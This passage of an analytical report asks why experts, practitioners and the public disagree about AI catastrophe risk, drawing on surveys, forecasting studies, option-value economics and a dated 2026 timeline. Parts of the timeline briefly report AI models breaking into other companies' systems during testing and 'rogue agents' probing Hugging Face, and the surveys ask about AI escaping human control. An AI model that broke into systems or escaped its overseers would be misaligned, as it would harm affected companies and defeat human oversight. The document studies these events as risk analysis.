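Different evidence would mostly change the two groups' minds. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour or dangerous technology in the real world, whereas the concerned group cared more about whether researchers could make AI safe. Ordinary signs of progress mattered surprisingly little. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether AI wrote successful apps and academic articles, or whether it raised US economic growth by 2030. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics. Judging by these forecasts, that should not have made either group much more worried.

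The finding about copying and shutdown was among those that most reduced disagreement between the groups. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical: as with the virology test, a consistent person with a low estimate can't also think a large increase is likely. Sceptics can therefore expect only small changes, even though a real event might surprise them greatly.

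Long-run expectations do not necessarily account for the other 95%. The researchers looked at events one at a time, and several surprises together might close much more of the gap. They may also have missed the best questions. But there is direct evidence that long-run expectations matter. The most informative question for the concerned group was the only one that extended beyond 2030: whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. That group gave this a 43% chance, and the sceptics gave it 2%.

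Surprisingly, the groups agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Suppose there is no danger unless that happens. Then the final estimates imply roughly the following:

Concerned: 0.88 × 23% = 20%

Sceptics: 0.90 × 0.13% = 0.12%

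Nearly all the disagreement is about P(D | A), the chance of disaster once the capability arrives. Anthropic's two groups, by contrast, disagreed about the capability but roughly agreed on its effect on employment.

However, the result depends on which capability A stands for. Participants also gave the year when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If A means that level of power, the groups strongly disagree about whether it will arrive this century. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still need people.

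The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question also covered a wider range of harms, which may explain part of the agreement. But including disasters short of extinction wasn't enough on its own to bring the groups together. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

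These results show that well-informed people can share much of the same evidence, understand each other and still have very different levels of concern. The expectations explanation predicts this, and the other two don't easily account for it. The results don't show how common either view is among experts, since there were only 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed.

### Where the expectations come from

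If an impressive AI result makes someone expect faster progress, and this makes them more worried, then capability evidence caused the concern by changing their expectations. A news story can cause concern in the same way. Expectations are a separate explanation only to the extent that they differ among people who have seen the same evidence and coverage.

Anthropic's survey suggests that experience with AI explains some of the difference. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work thought it would be able to do at least seven of the eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Some of this gap may exist because people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to try it. But Sacher and colleagues also found a large difference in present experience between staff and the public. Of the Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that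 a suitable task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

The two groups agreed on whether today's AI can do certain complex tasks, but not on how much time it saves. The researchers put people's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if those answers were right. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and according to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings contributed more to the gap than anything else.

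TecnoAndroid argues that better access to AI models can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made staff rate today's AI more highly. This is a fair point, but people can agree on how good AI is now and disagree about how fast it is improving. An employee who has watched several generations of models take over parts of their job has evidence about the speed of progress that an outsider lacks. IT之家 reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, some of the apparent difference in expectations may be a difference in evidence, and the public's expectations should rise as its use of AI catches up.

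Experience with publicly available AI doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though. US workers in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expected it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, only about half the figure for Anthropic staff. The rest of the gap could come from access to unreleased models, from the jobs people do at an AI company, or from the kind of person who chooses to work at one.

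Public expectations can also change quickly. Morning Consult asked 7,613 US adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September 2026. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, which is more than chance would easily produce in samples this large. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. Public discussion of AI surged that month after Coxon's resignation, and AI was also advancing, so either could have caused the increase. People's basic outlook on technology presumably didn't change in a month, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

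Business leaders' expectations have been more resistant to evidence. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, but 39% expected one over the next year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). If expectations simply followed results, they should have fallen. They might still be reasonable, since AI had improved and companies can take years to reorganise. The respondents may also have changed between surveys. But if leaders keep postponing the predicted reductions by another year whenever they fail to occur, their expectations are no longer responding much to evidence.

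Experts still disagree about AI's consequences when researchers tell them what capabilities to assume. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists asked to imagine rapid AI progress still forecast growth far below the 30% or more that appears in some academic models. The survey prominently displayed historical data, which may have kept their forecasts close to past growth rates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a similar split over jobs. Its "alarmed" camp expects AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, while its "patient" camp expects changes to take several decades or longer. The camps disagree partly about how fast AI will progress and partly about what obstacles companies will face in adopting it.

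Other people's opinions also shape expectations. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative events for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned). Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would assume their trusted peers had learned something new, though conformity could also play a part. Either way, a respected colleague's warning could change someone's expectations without that person seeing any new evidence about AI.

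The remaining disagreement seems to come from much broader beliefs about the world. The sceptics in the collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. These beliefs didn't come from new AI models or news stories, but they affect how people interpret both.

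## How much the fear of irreversible outcomes adds

Two people who agree on how likely an AI disaster is can differ greatly in how much it worries them if one pictures a disaster that society could contain and recover from and the other pictures permanent damage. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether society could recover, as well as about how fast capability will arrive. In the rough formula for worry, views on recovery belong in L, which stands for how bad and how permanent the disaster would be, so a survey that collects only probabilities won't measure them.

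Irreversibility might add to concern because it removes the chance to correct a mistake, which is a practical reason for caution even for someone who feels no fear. Irreversible disasters may also frighten people more. To measure how much irreversibility adds, researchers would have to separate these two effects from each other and from the effect of the disaster's size.

### What it is worth to wait

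The economic argument started with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows its future value. Preserving the land this year has an extra value because development can't be undone, and by next year you may know more and can still choose to develop. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year as Arrow and Fisher.

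A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new technology is worth 10 units if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Waiting a year loses 1 unit of value but reveals whether the technology is safe, and if it is unsafe you don't build it.

| | Unsafe case is a permanent loss of 90 | Unsafe case can be stopped at a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
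| Wait, then decide | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

If the damage would be permanent, waiting to use the technology is much better than using it now. If you can stop after a small loss, using it now is slightly better, because you learn whether it is safe and can still turn back. So two people who both put the danger at 10% should make opposite choices if they disagree about whether the damage can be stopped.

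Now let p be the probability that the technology is unsafe, L the loss if it is, and k the cost of waiting. Acting now is worth 10 × (1 − p) − p × L, and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p) − k. The first part is the same in both, so waiting is better whenever

p × L > k

With a permanent loss of 90, waiting is the better choice if the risk is above about 1.1%, but with a loss of 5, the risk has to be above 20%. An expert who puts the risk at 2% and wants to slow AI down may therefore be just as consistent as one who puts it at 15% and doesn't.

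Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of waiting as the difference between two averages:

E[max] − max E

The first term is the average payoff if you learn the facts before making the best choice, and the second is the average payoff if you make the best choice knowing only the averages. In the example, the first term is 9. The second is 0 if the loss is permanent and 8.5 if it isn't. The information is therefore worth 9 when the loss is permanent but only 0.5 when it isn't, and getting it reduces the payoff by 1 either way.

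The value of keeping an option open is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk. Even someone who cares only about the average result should pay to keep the option open. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, left this value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

### When waiting is a mistake

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which you still have to weigh against the costs. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. Fisher and Hanemann were answering a critic who had denied that quasi-option value is always positive. They thought the critic had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative. In their model, as in the example, acting at once is the better choice if the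 gain from acting early is greater than the expected loss in the bad case.

When the possible loss is large and permanent, a delay can be worthwhile even if it reveals little, provided that somebody runs tests in the meantime and acts on the results. If a year's delay reveals nothing, you face the same choice as before, with a loss of 1. But suppose that tests during the delay approve every safe technology and catch a share q of the unsafe ones. With a permanent loss of 90, waiting is then worth 9q − 1, which is better than acting now as long as the tests catch more than one unsafe technology in nine.

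Sometimes you can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. In their example, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the coast of California. They think this is unusual in environmental decisions. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

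AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can work on safeguards for existing models while nobody builds a stronger one, but some failures may appear only in the stronger model. If developers can learn most of what they need from a small trial, dependent learning justifies only that trial, not a full release. People who agree about the probability and permanence of a disaster could still disagree about a pause because they have different views of what they would learn during it.

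Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. If AI would speed up medical research, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. LEAP's median expert expected over a million fewer deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 9. Waiting also achieves little if a less careful rival builds the technology anyway, because the permanent loss can still happen.

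The example is also simpler than most real decisions because it offers only two choices. Governments can slow or restrict AI to many degrees, and economists have found that irreversibility doesn't always favour caution when there is a range of options. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

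### Dread and unfamiliarity

The option-value argument concerns how people should decide. The best-known psychological account of how they actually judge danger comes from Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). People's sense of how risky something is depends on much more than how many people it kills. A chart from the article, reproduced in Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, sorts the other traits that affect this judgment into two groups.

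The first group is about dread, which people feel toward hazards that are catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. In the chart's examples, people dread nuclear power but not X-rays. The second group is about unfamiliar hazards, meaning those that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Genetically engineered food is unfamiliar, but bees are not.

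Human extinction caused by AI has almost all of these traits, while online fraud has few. Yet only 3.4% named existential risk in the University College London survey, which suggests that dread does not largely determine what AI researchers worry about. Perhaps extinction seems too remote for most researchers to dread. Or dread may matter less to them than to the public, since technical experts tend to have a narrower idea of risk than lay people.

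Slovic's chart has no separate item for irreversibility, although "hard to reduce" and "dangerous to future generations" come close. Dreaded hazards also tend to be large, deadly and involuntary. Evidence that people dread AI would therefore not show that the permanence of the harm is the reason.

Dread may also distort the comparison between acting and waiting. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes consistent findings, for technologies from nuclear power to gene technology, that people who see a technology as risky also tend to see it as less useful. A technology can easily be both dangerous and useful, like the imaginary one in the example. But someone who dreads AI will probably underestimate its benefits too, and therefore underestimate what is lost by waiting. An enthusiast may instead underestimate the danger.

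### How much risk security practitioners would accept

In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely the first atomic bomb was to set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and then decide whether to go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had this decision in mind when it surveyed national security practitioners about AI in 2026. It wanted to know how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what likelihood they would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI training in 2023, supported the project.

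*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an IST survey. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so the median doesn't represent a typical view.

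Most respondents apparently didn't expect such a loss of control to be final. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%. "Outside human control" can describe a temporary loss, even though it sounds irreversible, so some respondents may have been thinking of an AI system that escapes its operators for a few days and does limited damage.

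IST asked respondents to choose a range for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the wealth and strategic advantage of leading in AI. The largest group (35%) would accept less than 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit.

IST then compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Only 56 people had given a concrete answer to both questions.

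| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The first two rows add up to the report's headline figure of 61% who put the risk at or above the level they would accept. But the ranges are fairly wide, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept 4% could fall in the same range on both questions and count towards the 61%, even though they find the risk acceptable. The share who were clearly over their own limit was 45%, although a chart title in the report's appendix uses the word "most". The comparison also leaves out about half the sample. Even if the 56 respondents it includes had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points either way.

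These answers still show that even people in the same profession have limits that differ at least twentyfold. In the example, permanence alone changed the acceptable risk by about that much. But a low limit can also come from thinking that AI leadership isn't worth much, and IST didn't ask people for their reasons. It also defined a catastrophe by the number of deaths, regardless of whether society would recover.

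The practitioners agreed much more about specific prohibitions than about acceptable percentages. Almost all of them (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fewer wanted to ban AI from starting military action that could escalate between countries (70%) or from mass surveillance (52%). The scale of the possible disaster seems to explain this order at least as well as its irreversibility does. Death is also irreversible, yet only 56% wanted to ban AI from using lethal force without human authorisation.

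IST's respondents also gave reasons to doubt that waiting would teach the US government much. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field, and the same share were sceptical. Many wrote that the government can't test AI systems independently, and others wrote that it has no procedure for acting on a warning. A delay would be worth more if the government first fixed these problems, so a practitioner could reasonably see better testing as more urgent than a pause.

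The results don't represent national security practitioners in general. IST recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals from other participants, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample recruited the same way wouldn't correct that bias, although according to the foreword the sample's size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction. All the respondents were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and 16 people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible.

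### Severity and concern in the MIT study

In a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

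For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% likely to be catastrophic within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. When the experts assumed practical, affordable precautions, this figure fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

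Every expert also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. The order was noticeably different:

| Risk | Rank by severity | Rank by concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | Joint 4th |
| Competition between AI developers or states | Joint 1st | Outside the top five |
| Concentration of power | 4th | 2nd |
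| False or misleading information | 5th | Outside the top five |
| Overreliance on AI and unsafe use | 20th | 8th |

If irreversibility added to concern, permanent harms should rank higher by concern than by severity. Concentration of power does, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who thought it would reinforce itself and be "difficult to reverse" by technical means alone. But dangerous capabilities, which include AI that can spread copies of itself, rank lower by concern than by severity. Overreliance rises the most in the table between the severity and concern rankings. Its harm is not obviously permanent, although people who depend on AI for long enough might lose skills they can't easily recover.

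The two rankings also come from different groups of people. Only experts who knew about a risk rated its severity, as few as 34 people for some risks, whereas all 272 could name any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside people's own fields may have been especially prominent in their minds, or that the severity scale didn't capture something the experts cared about. That could include irreversibility, but the study can't show whether it did.

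An outcome can be severe without being irreversible. The catastrophic level of the MIT scale covers threats to humanity's existence, but also a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Extinction would be permanent, whereas the world economy could recover from losing $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what it produces in a year.

The scale mentions reversibility directly only for environmental damage. Irreversible damage to habitats, such as the extinction of a species, ranks one level below catastrophic, and so below the $100 billion loss. The top level for democracy also includes "authoritarian lock-in", which implies that people can't easily get rid of the regime. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths. An expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of being catastrophic could therefore be thinking of a $100 billion loss or the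 end of humanity.

### Has any survey varied irreversibility alone?

No survey of experts or leaders about AI appears to have varied only whether the harm is permanent. AI Impacts asks about extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment", but doesn't ask any respondents about temporary disempowerment. IST asked about both catastrophe and extinction, but the two questions also differed in the number of deaths and the deadline. LEAP varied the speed of AI progress in its catastrophe forecasts. *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect* reports an economics experiment on the effect, but it doesn't study opinions about AI.

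A simple experiment could test how much irreversibility adds to concern. Researchers could tell every respondent that AI has a 5% chance of taking control of the world's main institutions. A random half would read that people regain control after ten years, and the other half that they never do, with the same number of deaths in both versions. Everyone would then say how worried they are, what probability they would accept and whether they would support a delay. Because the probability is fixed, a difference between the groups could not come from different estimates of how likely the disaster is.

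The researchers could also tell some people in each group that a delay would reveal nothing new about the danger. If support for waiting then fell sharply among those who had read about permanent loss of control, that would suggest they had wanted to wait in order to learn more, the motive Arrow and Fisher described. If support hardly changed, dread would be a more likely explanation, though some people might want to postpone a disaster for as long as possible.

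The experiment would have to use loss of control because extinction has no reversible version. But permanent loss of control affects many more people than ten years of it, since it includes every later generation. A difference between the groups would therefore reflect both fear of irreversibility and concern about a larger total harm. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about a reversible loss of control that lasts several centuries.

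## What moved first in 2022–2023 and in 2026

If concern follows media attention, it should rise only after coverage does, whereas evidence of what AI can do can raise concern before the press notices a new capability. The order of events therefore helps distinguish the two explanations. AI Impacts surveyed researchers a few months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and again about a year after it. In 2026, companies, campaigners and lawmakers issued a series of disclosures, petitions and warnings with exact dates.

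### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

The first of these surveys ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and the second from 5 to 24 October 2023. Between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause (March 2023), the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction (May 2023), and news coverage of AI grew about sixfold. Grace and colleagues report these changes in researchers' answers:

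| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can outperform humans at every task | by 2029 | by 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | by 2060 | by 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation | by 2164 | by 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of the same | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
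| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% |

Researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they didn't become more worried about its consequences, and on two measures they became less worried. The median answers to the direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10% in both years, depending on the wording, though fewer than 170 people answered each version in 2022.

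The 13-year change is large compared with the one-year change in the same forecast between 2016 and 2022. The dates themselves are less reliable than the change, because they depend heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the change between the two surveys, which were 14 months apart. But AI Impacts used both wordings in both surveys, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022. The 48-year change for occupations is less reliable. That forecast was 2136 in 2016 and moved 28 years later in 2022, before moving 48 years earlier in 2023.

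AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the results, because respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample. Unfinished surveys are a bigger concern. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about outcomes. If unworried people were more likely to give up, the 2022 figures exaggerate concern. But this would explain the whole drop from 48% to 38% only if no more than about 7% of those who didn't answer the question would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That seems too low, though the real drop may well have been smaller than ten points.

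### Why earlier dates need not mean more worry

The wording of the questions partly explains why researchers moved the arrival of such powerful machines 13 years closer without raising their estimates of the danger. Respondents answered the question about outcomes on the assumption that these machines will exist, so their answers give only the probability of danger if the machines arrive, P(D | A). Someone who thinks the danger is the same whenever the machines arrive should give the same answer whether they expect them in 2047 or 2060. The direct questions in the 2022 survey had no deadline either. AI Impacts added a version with a 100-year deadline in 2023, so there are no 2022 answers to compare it with.

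Even a question with a deadline might have shown very little. Drawing a straight line between the 2022 forecasts for 2029 and 2060 gives about a 33% chance that the machines would exist by 2047. The 2023 forecast was 50%. Take someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% if the machines arrive, and expects any disaster to follow quickly. Their probability of a disaster by 2047 would be

2022: 0.33 × 5% = 1.7%

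2023: 0.50 × 5% = 2.5%

The increase is less than one percentage point, and respondents who favour round numbers might not have changed their answers. A large change in what researchers expect AI to be able to do can therefore barely change the probability of catastrophe they report.

This doesn't explain why the mean fell. If AI Impacts' respondents had agreed with LEAP's panellists that faster progress is more dangerous, the earlier dates should have raised P(D | A) too. Perhaps they didn't think speed mattered much, or something may have reassured them, such as the government response that lowered a few people's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration that spring. Two surveys of different people can't show whether opposite effects cancelled out.

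The results are hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the media explanation, in which coverage inflates P(D). Researchers' average estimate of an extremely bad outcome went down during a year with two famous open letters and heavy news coverage of AI. The share who wanted more emphasis on safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a constant subject of news, and by only two more points by 2023. The share who attributed other people's concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, so the public debate doesn't seem to have persuaded many researchers.

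Capability evidence better explains the earlier dates, although ChatGPT's fame could have contributed. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both surveys, and the forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. General excitement about AI should have moved nearly all the forecasts earlier. The mixed pattern suggests respondents judged each task separately, though some of the 11 may have moved later by chance.

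The expectations explanation fits the steady median best, since the median was also 5% in 2016, when AI was far weaker. But a median can stay at a round number while opinions change around it, and a different team's 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences found a median of 2%. The median for AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled by December 2024, but if the events of early 2023 caused the increase, it did not appear until after October 2023.

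### The events of 2026

The dates for 2026 are much more precise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a timeline up to the end of July. Several of the later dates come from The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a student publication, and from Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, an Austrian article on Jacob Coxon.

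| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden security flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for the public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into other companies' systems during testing |
| 23 July | A member of Congress introduces the AI Kill Switch Act |
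| 28 July | Employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | METR publishes a 91-page report on the July incident |
| 3–4 September | Two members of Congress announce a bill to ban superintelligence, and state lawmakers urge AI companies to agree on a pace |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12–13 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay in favour of a collective slowdown |
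| 13–20 September | Pollsters question the American public |

### Company staff

In the employee letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. Anthropic had made much the same argument in June, when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. The signatories didn't mention the break-in that OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter, although Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

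The idea therefore came before the break-in, though the break-in may still have persuaded more people to sign. The dates of the signatures would show whether it did, since anyone who signed before learning of the break-in can't have been reacting to it. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating the petition before they published it.

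About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. If the break-in was the main motive, OpenAI's staff should also have signed at the highest rate, because it involved their own company's models. The percentages are rough, since the staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who don't work on AI research. Amodei's signature may also have encouraged Anthropic's employees. Still, the pattern suggests that people's existing beliefs about AI affected who signed at least as much as closeness to the incident.

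The letter is also a weak measure of concern, because a person who thinks disaster unlikely could sign it as a precaution. CNN's headline was *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), but the signatories asked only for the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Some did want to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required slowing the race, whereas a colleague, Dean Ball, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

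Coxon and Hubinger cited both evidence and expectations in their warnings. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes both posts. Coxon pointed to progress that everyone in the field had witnessed, and predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Anthropic had found that this self-improvement was "happening faster than we thought". In terms of the earlier formula, Hubinger had seen results that raised P(A) and already believed that P(D | A) was high.

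Neither of them needed the press to learn this, and the surge of coverage came after their posts. Some of their colleagues had been worried for longer. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI s varováním* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning of a world in peril, two months before Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos. These three were worried before the coverage, but three people who spoke out can't show when the typical employee became worried.

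### Officials, legislators and executives

American officials also acted before the September coverage, and even before the July break-in became public. Nolan reports that by late July the Trump administration had spent two months restricting the most advanced models. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. These leaders were reacting to what particular AI systems could do, as the evidence explanation predicts. But their concern seems to have been about who could use the models, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction.

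The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners also predates OpenAI's disclosure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues began the project in October 2025 and closed the survey on 15 July 2026, six days earlier, so neither the break-in nor Coxon's warning influenced the practitioners whose estimates of catastrophe were above their own limits. The institute published the results in September, when readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to both.

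The push for legislation began before Coxon resigned, so the coverage didn't start it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident in a press release, according to The Stanford Review. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, as ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* reports. The next day, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree on a pace for development. The coverage may still have brought in new people, as Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Coxon's post reached legislators who had largely avoided the issue.

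Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training. A week after the disclosure, he said in an interview that companies might have to pace AI development. Altman had first-hand information about the incident, so his comments look like a response to evidence.

Amodei's essay, by contrast, appeared only after coverage of Coxon's post had spread around the world. Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind then supported the essay in writing, Kleine Zeitung reports. But Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, so the idea was probably not new to Amodei. Coxon claimed that many executives soften their language for the press and are more fearful in private. If that is right, the coverage changed what executives were willing to say more than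 what they believed. An anonymous survey would then be a better guide than public statements to when concern began.

Safety advocates and companies also responded differently to the July incident. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that some safety advocates fear freely downloadable models will soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Within a week of the disclosure, however, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence. Both groups had seen the same evidence and headlines but drew conclusions that suited their existing views, and often their business interests.

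### When an incident is both evidence and news

Most people learn about an incident from the news, so evidence and coverage usually reach them on the same day, but some people find out earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* begins its account of the break-in on 16 July, with Hugging Face, one of the companies affected. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly five days later. A survey of staff at both companies during those five days could have measured the effect of the evidence with almost no influence from coverage.

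The incident followed related activity on 13 May that OpenAI failed to detect at the time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). Because nobody had noticed this activity, it could not have raised concern then. Survey results should therefore be compared with the date when respondents learned of a capability, which differs between groups and can be months after the event.

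New evidence can also appear without a new incident. METR's August report added detail about the July incident, and Platformer described renewed debate within days over whether lawmakers should speed up work on pacing AI. People had learned more about how the AI models behaved, so the debate may not have been only a delayed effect of media coverage.

The 15 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered both Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who became more worried that month may therefore have been reacting to a warning, a stronger model or both.

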